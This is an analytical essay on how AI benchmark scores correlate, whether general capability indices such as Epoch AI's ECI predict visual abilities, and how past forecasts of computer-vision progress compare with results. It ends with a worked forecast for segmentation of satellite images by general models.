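Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (A later passage on the same page swaps the last two figures and counts 15 benchmarks, but only the first version fits Epoch AI's conclusion that correlations are nearly as high across categories as within them.) The categories are mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so the figures do not show how well text scores predict visual ones.

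The correlations are also less reliable than they look. Some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common, and with five models, swapping first and third place lowers a rank correlation from 1 to 0.6. The models were also released years apart, so two unrelated skills will appear correlated if both have improved over time. GPT-2 XL, from 2019, will score below Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025, on almost any test.

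Principal component analysis is another way to measure how much benchmarks have in common. The first component is the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. Each later component is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

With two benchmarks on a common scale and a positive correlation *r*, the arithmetic is short. The first component is the sum of the two scores and the second is the difference between them. Their shares of the variance are

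$$\frac{1 + r}{2} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1 - r}{2}$$

If a text test and a visual test have a correlation of 0.8, the first principal component explains 90% of the variance and the second explains 10%. The first is a good summary for many purposes, but a forecaster who wants to predict vision from text can't ignore the second, because it contains everything that distinguishes a model that is good at text and poor at vision from one with the opposite profile.

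Greg Burnham applied this method to the data behind the ECI in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, after filling the gaps in the table with estimates from its nearest matches. The first component accounted for about half the variance. All its weights were positive, and the 12 benchmarks that made up 80% of the total weight had similar weights, from 0.19 to 0.30. A model with a high value on this component is good at more or less every benchmark in the list. But none of those 12 benchmarks is mainly a test of vision.

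The second component was much smaller. These are its largest weights:

| Benchmark | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work as an agent | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Tasks on a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| VideoMME | Answers questions about videos | −0.35 |
| OSWorld | Tasks on a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Builds factories in a video game | 0.33 |
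| VPCT | Predicts where a ball will fall | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solves research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

A model with a high value on this component does better on agent tasks than its general level suggests, and worse on videos, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, which explains the title's "Claudiness", and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. The lowest five included both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, so the component has little to do with overall capability.

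This should not be called a vision component, because OSUniverse and OSWorld also involve reading a screen but have positive weights, while FrontierMath requires no vision but has a negative weight. The component was also only slightly larger than random data would produce. Still, it is one of the few signs in these tables that visual scores can deviate consistently from general capability.

### One ability, or many that rise together

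Burnham offers two explanations for the large first component. In what he calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who increases it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are independent and each takes separate work. Developers work on all of them because customers want them all, so the scores still rise together.

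Invented numbers show why a table of benchmark scores can't separate the two. Suppose a developer releases three models:

| Release | Text test | Visual test |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 30 |
| Second | 55 | 45 |
| Third | 70 | 60 |

In the deep world, each release improved the single underlying ability, which raised both scores by 15 points. In the contingent world, one team collected better text and another collected better labelled pictures, and each team's work raised the score on its own test by 15 points. In both worlds, the correlation between the scores is 1 and the first component accounts for all the variance.

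If the developer improved only the text data for a fourth release, the visual score would rise to 75 in the deep world and stay at 60 in the contingent world. Benchmark tables rarely contain such a case, because developers usually change the text, pictures, model size and training methods at once. But the controlled experiments on fairly small models, which varied only the text, found that more text raises scores on visual questions.

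Burnham takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. He considers developers' spending on specialised training data stronger evidence. But this is not conclusive either, because specialised data might also improve a model at other tasks.

Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (August 2026) still listed the cause of the correlations as an open question. It also reported that models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI has not named, and which developers are unlikely to have trained them on. This result favours some generalisation. Burnham had suggested a test of this kind, using an unusual benchmark that no developer had prepared for. However, outsiders do not know what a model has trained on, so they can't be sure which tasks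 are unusual for it.

The answer matters for vision because training data for fine perception, such as labelled tissue slides or satellite pictures, is expensive and has few other uses. If the contingent account is right, models will improve at these tasks only while somebody pays for the data, regardless of how the index changes.

### Release dates and the number of dimensions

Several later studies also found one dominant dimension. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that it explains almost 70% of the variance, with up to three dimensions above chance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% across 156 models and 10 benchmarks.

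These percentages mostly follow from the correlations. If every pair among 12 benchmarks had a correlation of 0.79, the first component would account for (1 + 11 × 0.79) / 12, or 81%, of the variance. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports an average rank correlation of 0.79 across 12 benchmarks and a first component that accounts for 79% of the variance.

Zhu then examined how much of the common dimension reflects the passage of time. The main analysis applied factor analysis, a related method that considers only the variation benchmarks share, to 96 models and settings with complete scores. The first factor held 74.5% of the shared variance, and release date accounted for about half the variation in models' scores on that factor. After Zhu removed the trend over time from each benchmark, the factor's share fell to 59.6%, though the size of this fall is very uncertain (14.9 points,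 95% interval −5 to 33). Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, similarly found that the dominant factor in a large set of scores appeared to be a proxy for the number of weights in each model.

Newer and larger models really are better, so time and size are more than nuisance variables. But a correlation that comes mainly from comparing old models with new ones is little help in choosing between two models released in the same month.

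Zhu also hid one benchmark and predicted its scores from the other 11. For four benchmarks of professional and agent work, the average of the others explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors' advantage over the average was small but statistically clear with linear methods, and it reversed with methods based on decision trees. The same test on a visual benchmark would show how well text scores predict visual ones, but Zhu left out MMMU-Pro, the only multimodal benchmark in the set, because including it would have cut the sample from 96 to at most 66.

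In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) argues that the common dimension, called "G" after the general factor psychologists find in human test scores, has become less dominant. On four text benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among the next seven, and 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when models that reason at length appeared. Krakauer interprets this decline as growing specialisation.

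The last figure is very weak evidence. Scores from four models can yield at most three components, and the first would usually explain more than half the variance even if the scores were random. Krakauer acknowledges that so few models can't confirm a second factor. When he added models one at a time to a growing sample, the first component still explained 93% of the variance at the end. The benchmarks are also all text, so we could learn little about visual ability from a change in how their scores correlate.

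A 2026 extension of the ECI uses four axes instead of one. It began with a contradiction that appears when people are placed on the same scale as models. Three volunteers got almost everything right on VPCT, while skilled people without expert knowledge scored 22% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Many models do worse than people on VPCT but better on GPQA Diamond, so a single number can't represent both results.

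The extension gives each model, and each group of people, four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄. Each benchmark has four weights, *a*₁ to *a*₄, for how much it draws on each ability, and a difficulty *d*. Leaving aside an allowance for guessing, the expected score is

$$\sigma(a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 + a_3\theta_3 + a_4\theta_4 - d)$$

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI. A high ability on one axis can make up for a low one on another.

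The main weakness is sparse data. Only 6% of the table is filled, with about six scores per model or group of people, and many different sets of axes fit those scores about equally well. Without further assumptions, repeated runs settled on two different sets. The extension then adds the assumptions that experts are at least as good as non-experts on every axis and that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. With both assumptions, the ten runs agreed on the axes, though four still ranked the groups of people differently. With three axes instead of four, the runs disagreed even under both assumptions. The four-axis version predicted held-out scores far better than a single number did, so there is probably more than one dimension, but the particular axes depend heavily on the assumptions.

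The four axes represent abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agent tasks and older question-answering tests, and none represents vision. VPCT is on the first axis with ARC-AGI, whose grids models usually receive as text. Another statistical grouping of Epoch AI's benchmarks placed GeoBench with mathematics and science exams. VPCT may test reasoning more than sight. But such methods need several benchmarks to identify an ability, so with only two or three visual tests in the data, they could hardly have found a separate visual ability.

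### Does a point of capability always mean the same?

Even if an index ranks models correctly, the distances between their scores may mean little. According to Epoch AI, a 10-point gain on the ECI should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this, comparing the ECI to IQ. Psychologists defined the IQ scale so that the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145, but nobody has measured the two steps as equal amounts of intelligence.

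The S-shaped curve has the same role in the ECI. Suppose four successive models score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on a benchmark. On the ECI's curve, these scores are equal steps in capability, so progress looks steady. If capability instead rose in proportion to the score, the steps would be 23, 15 and 7 points, and progress would appear to slow. Both curves rank the models in the same order, and the scores alone are not enough to determine which curve is right.

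According to the critique, replacing the usual curve with a similar one would leave the broad picture unchanged, but a larger problem is that people design new benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. If each new benchmark covered a narrower range of difficulty than the last, small improvements would produce large rises in score, and the index might keep climbing while real progress slowed. Using the formula to distinguish this from steady progress requires assuming that scores on all benchmarks follow curves that differ only in position and slope. For the same reason, the roughly constant gain of 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues found on their original scale is less informative than the order of the models.

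### From text scores to scores on pictures

The most direct comparison of text and visual scores comes from *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (2026), which covers 17 language models and the multimodal models built on them. The average score on eight text benchmarks had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the average on eight multimodal ones. The fitted line was

$$\text{multimodal score} = 59.2 + 0.23 \times \text{text score}$$

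When a language model scored 10 points higher on text, the multimodal model built from it scored only about 2.3 points higher on questions about pictures.

Some of the correlation probably comes from questions that models can answer without seeing the images. The eight multimodal benchmarks include AI2D and MMMU, on which models can get more than half the answers right from the text alone. *DatBench* (2026), a filtered collection of visual tests, discarded 72% of the questions in its "general" category for the same reason. The correlation is therefore partly between two measures of language ability, and recalculating it with only the questions that need the image would give a fairer figure.

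The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, keeps separate indices for text and vision, with five benchmarks in each. The vision benchmarks test navigation, intuitive physics, mental visualisation, puzzles and reasoning about physical action. In late 2025, its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported that Gemini 3 Pro led both indices and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged second place on both, so the top two models were in the same order for text and vision.

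The order of models can be quite different on individual tasks. On BabyVision, Claude Opus 4.5 scored less than a third of what Gemini 3 Pro did, and among the six models Rasheed and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5 came second in segmentation but last in object detection. Under the ECI's formula, a model with higher capability has a higher expected score on every benchmark, so one of Fable 5's two results would have to be noise. A general index is therefore a reasonable guide to a model's average on broad visual questions, but detection scores are a better guide to whether the model can draw accurate boxes around objects.

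## How forecasting methods fare against the record in vision

Researchers and volunteers have made dated forecasts for visual tasks since at least 2016, and enough of the dates have passed to compare the forecasts with results. Most of these forecasts were made by extrapolating a benchmark's past scores or by asking experts for dates. Few were made by reasoning from a task's difficulty and data or by estimating a score from a general index, so testing those methods requires working out what they would have predicted.

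### Extending a benchmark's own curve

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines many volunteers' predictions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) compared 69 of these forecasts with the results. Benchmark scores rose faster than the forecasters expected, while computing hardware and the number of research papers grew more slowly than they expected.

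Prieto's data include 19 questions about visual benchmarks. The table shows seven of them, each with the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the combined forecast. Well-calibrated ranges of this kind contain the result half the time.

| Best score on the benchmark | Forecast range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COCO detection (AP), June 2021 | 57.3–57.6 | 58.7 |
| COCO detection (AP), January 2022 | 57.6–62.1 | 63.3 |
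| COCO detection (AP), February 2023 | 60.9–66.2 | 65.4 |
| Cityscapes segmentation (mIoU), June 2021 | 83.3–83.4 | 84.3 |
| PASCAL-Context segmentation (mIoU), June 2021 | 58.9–59.0 | 60.5 |
| PASCAL-Context segmentation (mIoU), February 2023 | 61.7–65.5 | 68.9 |
| miniImageNet, one example per class (accuracy), February 2023 | 87.1–91.0 | 86.1 |

The result was above the range on 10 of the 19 questions, twice as many as there should have been, and below it on one. Prieto saw no sudden jumps in the COCO or PASCAL-Context records that would excuse the misses. When months passed without a new record, the forecasters seem to have drifted towards predicting no change. They would probably have done better to trust the trend of the previous several years.

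Extrapolating from a short stretch of curve can also overestimate progress. The best score on COCO rose by 4.6 points in the seven months to January 2022. A straight line through the scores at the start and end of that period gives 71.8 for February 2023, and a curve that removes the same share of the remaining error each month gives 70.5. The actual score was 65.4. The volunteers' median forecast of 63.5, made before either of the two results, was much closer.

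Averages were easier to forecast than single benchmarks. Six of the 19 questions concerned composite indices of image classification or object detection, and five of those results fell inside the forecast range, compared with only three of the other 13. Part of the difference arose because the forecasters often gave wider ranges for the composites. But CLIP's average results were also smooth, while its results on individual datasets were erratic.

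In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley started a contest with prize money, in which professional forecasters predicted scores on two visual and two text benchmarks. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reported the first results:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial CIFAR-10: small pictures altered to fool the network | 70.4% | 66.6% |
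| Something Something v2: actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| MMLU: multiple-choice exams | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| MATH: competition problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |

The forecasts for the visual benchmarks missed by 2 to 4 points, and the one for MATH missed by almost 38. In 2021 vision still progressed mostly through specialised networks, whose scores rose gradually. MATH was a new benchmark with a best score of 6.9%, so there were few earlier results to extrapolate from. A single language model then raised the score by more than 40 points on the day the forecasts came due. The day before, the forecast of 12.7% was still slightly above the best score.

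General models have since made jumps of this kind on visual tasks. At the end of 2024, the best score on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, was 24.5%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that 421 people gave a median forecast of 60% for the end of 2025, more than double that score, but the result was 72.6%. Their forecasts were closer for software (88% on SWE-Bench Verified, against a result of 80.9%) and mathematics (40% on FrontierMath, against a result of 40.7%).

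Forecasters also sometimes expect too much progress. The scenario *AI 2027* made detailed predictions for 2025, and its publisher, the AI Futures Project, found that measured progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026).

### Asking experts for dates

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey in which machine learning researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. Levermore (2023) checked them six and a half years later. Three depended on vision:

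| Milestone | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Met by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Sort pictures of unfamiliar kinds of object into classes | 2, 4.5, 6.5 | Yes |
| Recognise an object after one labelled picture | 4.5, 8, 20 | No |
| Turn a short video into a realistic video from another angle | 5, 10, 20 | Yes |

Levermore scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and saying 50% every time gives 0.25. A milestone counted as feasible if a laboratory could reach it within a year of trying, so Levermore used the probabilities for five and a half years after the survey, rounded down to the nearest one the experts had given. That makes them 50%, 10% and 10% for the three visual milestones, and the Brier score is

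$$\frac{(1-0.5)^2 + (0-0.1)^2 + (1-0.1)^2}{3} = \frac{0.25 + 0.01 + 0.81}{3} \approx 0.36$$

The experts' score on the three vision milestones is worse than they would have got by giving every milestone a 50% chance, mostly because the video milestone was reached earlier than they thought likely. Three milestones are too few to judge the experts' forecasting. Their score over all 32 milestones was 0.21, which Levermore calls fairly good. It would have been worse if every forecast date had been 1.5 times closer or further away.

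The experts got the total about right. Their probabilities implied about nine milestones, and Levermore counted ten. But a forecaster who expected ten and gave every milestone the same 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, so there is little evidence that the experts knew which milestones would come first. Their score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the milestones, which suggests they knew something about the order, but Levermore ran only one shuffle.

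The forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. Some respondents gave the year in which a milestone would have a 50% chance, and others gave its chance by a fixed year. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the 2023 survey, the first wording produced a forecast of 17 years until machines outperform people at every task, and the second produced one of 34 years. With the two wordings combined, the forecast date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The 2,778 researchers also expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow in September 2026.

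Milestones can also lose their meaning. The 2016 survey asked about learning from a single picture and gave the example of a system that sees one labelled photograph of a platypus and must then recognise platypuses in nature photographs. The median forecast, combining both wordings, was 9.4 years, or about the end of 2025. A general model can now name a platypus without being shown an example, because its training data already contained many. That is enough for most users, but the milestone concerned an object the system had never seen, and such objects are hard to find for a model trained on much of the internet. The researchers had imagined a better way of learning from few examples, but developers met much of the need by training on far more examples.

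### Reasoning from difficulty and data

*What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) argues that extrapolating curves works for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level. For tasks it can't do, a forecaster should ask how much computing power, data and feedback the task requires. Erdil's main evidence is that people who extrapolated in the past pictured future AI as a better version of the AI of their time. In the mid-2010s, when networks like the ImageNet classifiers dominated, economists described AI as a technology for cheap prediction. A 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do left out image generation, programming and answering questions about a text.

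One forecast that Erdil criticises depends on a figure from computer vision. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. He multiplied the 20% of tasks exposed to language models by 23%, the share of vision tasks that another study had found worth automating, to get 4.6% of tasks. Erdil accepts this as an estimate for slightly better versions of the models of the time, but it leaves out everything that AI would newly become able to do. The 23% is also likely to change. If much of the cost of automating a visual task is labelling pictures and training a network for it, a general model that needs neither makes more tasks worth automating.

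Erdil's own estimate for human-level AI starts from evolution, which found the brain's learning algorithm with at most 10⁴⁵ arithmetic operations. Researchers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰. Erdil assumes that the amount needed is equally likely to fall within any factor of ten between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵, and that the total compute used grows a thousandfold by 2030. This growth covers 3 of the 15 factors of ten, giving a 20% chance, which Erdil halves to allow for errors in the model. Starting from 10²⁶ would give 3 in 19, or 16%, before halving. The result depends almost entirely on the upper limit and the even spread of probability, so it is more useful as an argument against near-zero probabilities than as a prediction of when human-level AI will arrive.

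The argument is more useful for predicting the order in which AI reaches human level at different abilities. Evolution has had far longer to refine sight and movement than scientific reasoning, so Erdil expected AI to reach human level in science before perception. This prediction held up over the following year and a half. In 2026, AI systems solved famous mathematical problems, while the best model on BabyVision that January scored little more than half as high as adults.

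The amount of available data also explains some of the order within vision. General models read text in pictures about as well as people, and a program can produce labelled examples by printing any text into a picture. The same models are bad at labelling cell types on tissue slides, which takes a trained pathologist.

Depth estimation is the counterexample. Computer-rendered scenes come with the exact distance of every pixel, and GenCeption learned to estimate depth mainly from such scenes. Yet in September 2026 the best general model was still well behind a specialised network, and developers had apparently not made much use of the available data. Difficulty and data therefore give a rough idea of what it would cost to add an ability, but when it arrives also depends on whether a developer decides to pay for it.

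Steinhardt's later forecasts combined this reasoning with the curve. In July 2022 he listed possible sources of improvement on MATH, such as larger models and better prompts, and estimated how much each would add. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, much nearer the middle than the professional forecasters had managed a year earlier. He had forgotten that larger models usually also train on more data. Nobody seems to have published a forecast of this kind for a visual benchmark.

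### A general index, reading and detection

Epoch AI's general index includes no test of reading printed text or drawing boxes, but the scores that Rasheed and colleagues reported in September 2026 allow a rough check. The table uses their scores on scientific questions with pictures as a stand-in for general capability.

| Model | Scientific questions | Reading text in pictures | Object detection (F1) |
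|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.8 | 98.1 | 89.1 |
| Qwen 3.8-Max | 82.3 | 94.8 | 87.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 81.6 | 96.3 | 67.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 81.2 | 97.5 | 31.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 81.2 | 96.3 | 46.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 93.8 | 69.7 |

Reading scores are easy to predict. A forecaster who predicted the average, 96.1, for every model would be off by 1.2 points on average. An index would do about as well, mainly because every score is close to the ceiling.

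On detection, the same forecaster would miss by 17.6 points, and an index would help little. Five of the models are within 1.8 points of each other on scientific questions, so any curve based on that score would predict similar detection scores for them unless it were extremely steep, but their actual scores run from 31.1 to 87.0. A steep curve would also fail, because it would rank Gemini 3.1 Pro last, although that model came third. The six models' ranks in reading are also almost uncorrelated with their ranks in detection (a rank correlation of −0.06).

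Rasheed and colleagues don't explain the spread, but the most likely cause is developers' choices. Almost every customer wants a model that can read documents and screenshots, and training examples are easy to get, so all six developers have presumably worked on it. Fewer customers need a model to draw boxes around every object in a picture, and a developer can leave that out and still have a model that does well on most benchmarks.

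Fable 5's other scores suggest that its problem is narrower than poor vision in general. It scored 87.0 at finding a single described object and 70.9 at segmentation, so it can locate objects and output coordinates. The detection test appears to use crowded scenes, where a model has to list many bounding boxes. Fable 5 may have had little training in producing such lists, or the required format may not have suited it.

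A wide spread probably means that the weaker models could improve quickly, since at least one developer has already found a way. A narrow spread can mean that the models are all good, as in reading, or all weak, as in image restoration, where the five models tested scored within half a decibel of each other and far below the specialised network. An index would predict those five scores well too, but it would not show when they will rise.

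### What changes when one model does many tasks

Asking who is building a network for a task is less useful to forecasters now than it was in the 2010s, because an ability can appear without a project aimed at it. GenCeption, tuned mainly on rendered people, also worked on real animals and robots. Veo 3, a video generator, could solve small mazes, although outsiders can't rule out that it had trained on mazes.

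General progress does not improve every ability, however. All six models in the September 2026 study did badly at outlining objects in satellite pictures and at naming cell types on tissue slides. Some abilities get worse. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash was less accurate than Gemini 2.0 Flash at judging the shape of a bird's tail. Forecasters therefore need to test new models on tasks that nobody has advertised, rather than assume success on any of them.

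**Elicitation.** A model can score far lower with a plain prompt than with light tuning or tools. Light tuning nearly quadrupled LLaVA's ImageNet accuracy, and splitting detection into small questions more than tripled GPT-4o's score. A forecast extrapolated from the original scores would have depended as much on the prompt as on the model's ability.

Help of this kind doesn't always work. The method that raised GPT-4o's detection score lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's. Rasheed and colleagues found that more reasoning improved GPT-6 Astra's segmentation only up to a point. A large gain is most likely when there is evidence that the model already has the information, such as when a probe on its vision encoder does much better than the model's own answers.

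Whoever writes a forecast question has to specify what help models may use. Steinhardt's contest did not let models use a calculator on MATH, and the best eligible score in June 2023 was 69.6%. A reader of *AI forecasting two years in* pointed out that GPT-4 had reached 84.3% soon afterwards by writing and running code. Both figures are correct, and the 15-point gap between them is close to the 19 points that the best eligible score gained in the year to June 2023.

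A single release can also raise the best score on many tasks at once. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score of the six models on 32 of the study's 34 capabilities. It led the next best model by 27 points in video segmentation, 23 in locating body joints and 28 in locating structures in 3D medical scans. Separate forecasts for these tasks would all have been too low because of this one release.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten visual tasks a 20% chance that a general model will pass the specialists within a year. If the tasks are independent, the chance that general models pass the specialists on none of them is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. If everything depends on whether one very good model comes out, the chance of none is 80% and the chance of all ten is 20%. The expected number is two in both cases. The actual dependence between tasks is somewhere between these extremes, because GPT-6 Astra's lead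 was only 0.2 decibels in restoration and 0.7 points on tissue slides, and a release affects the tasks that share whatever its developer improved.

### Drexler's specialised services

In a January 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI should be pictured as a growing collection of services, each focused on a task, rather than as one all-purpose agent. He expected general intelligence to be a property of the whole collection, in which one service would develop new services. This fitted the computer vision of the time, which used a separate network for each task.

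OpenAI described GPT-2 a month later. In 2023, Drexler wrote that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but that language models had shown that one general technology could provide many services. He kept the rest of his account because developers can adapt a general model to a focused role, which makes specialised systems easier to produce.

A critic of the report made the economic argument the same year with hypothetical figures. If automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion, ten tasks cost $10 trillion, and companies will automate the most profitable ones first and the others much later. If a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion, ten tasks cost $1.009 trillion. Once the general model exists, automation should spread very quickly. The critic still expected specialised models to survive, because a small model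 costs less to run.

The record in vision supports parts of both accounts. Developers no longer need a new network for every visual task, and this is where Drexler's account has held up worst. But general models now call specialised networks for exact outlines and distances, and coding agents train new specialists for a few dollars a session, much like the service he described that develops other services. The rapid spread the critic described has been uneven. In September 2026, after developers had paid for their general models, specialists still led by wide margins on satellite pictures and tissue slides. Adapting a model may be cheap, but someone still has to decide it is worth doing and collect suitable examples.

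### A forecast for satellite pictures

GPT-6 Astra scored 26.4 mIoU at outlining described objects in satellite pictures, the best of the six general models. RSRefSeg 2, a specialised network, scored 75.5. What will be the best score by a general model on the same test at the end of 2027? For this forecast, the model receives only the picture and the description. It has no limit on reasoning time, and its developer may have trained it on other satellite pictures, but it can't call a specialised network.

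Seven comparisons give a base rate to start from. Each compares an older and a newer general model on the same visual test, and the two models are mostly a year to a year and a half apart. The last column shows how much of the gap between the older model's score and 100% the newer model closed.

| Test | Older score | Newer score | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection (Roboflow) | 33.7 | 82.1 | 73% |
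| Operating a computer (OSWorld) | 24.5 | 72.6 | 64% |
| Birds: bill length | 72 | 86 | 50% |
| Birds: colours | 47 | 61 | 26% |
| Birds: patterns | 56 | 65 | 20% |
| Birds: shapes | 49 | 47 | −4% |
| Birds: tail shape | 32 | 23 | −13% |

The median share of the gap closed is 26%. On satellite pictures, the specialist's score of 75.5 is a more realistic ceiling than 100, which leaves a gap of 49.1 points. Closing 26% of that gap gives a score of about 39, and closing 73% gives 62. The median is a weak base rate because five of the seven rows compare the same two models.

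**Task properties.** The targets are small, everyday photographs are rarely taken from above, and mIoU penalises inexact edges. All six models scored between 11.2 and 26.4, which suggests that no developer has made the task a priority. But the specialist's score shows that the pictures contain enough information to do the task, and labelled examples already exist.

GPT-6 Astra scored 81.3 at segmentation on more ordinary pictures, so it can produce outlines, but little of that ability has carried over to satellite pictures. Tuning could change this quickly, as it did for naming aircraft types in aerial and satellite pictures. More training on text would probably help the model understand the descriptions, but that is not the main difficulty.

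A reasonable median is 48, with an 80% range from 29 to 76. The median is above the base rate because the question concerns the best model from any developer, and because past forecasts for visual benchmarks were more often too low than too high. The lower end allows for the possibility that no developer works on satellite images. The upper end leaves about a 10% chance that a general model matches the specialist.

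If the model may call a specialised network, it could pass the request to RSRefSeg 2 and return the result. A score near 75 is therefore probably possible already, and a median of 77 with a range from 68 to 85 seems reasonable for the end of 2027. The next few releases will be the best evidence for the forecast without tools. If a second developer's model scores above 40 without tools by the middle of 2027, that median should rise to about 60, because developers will evidently have started to work on the task.
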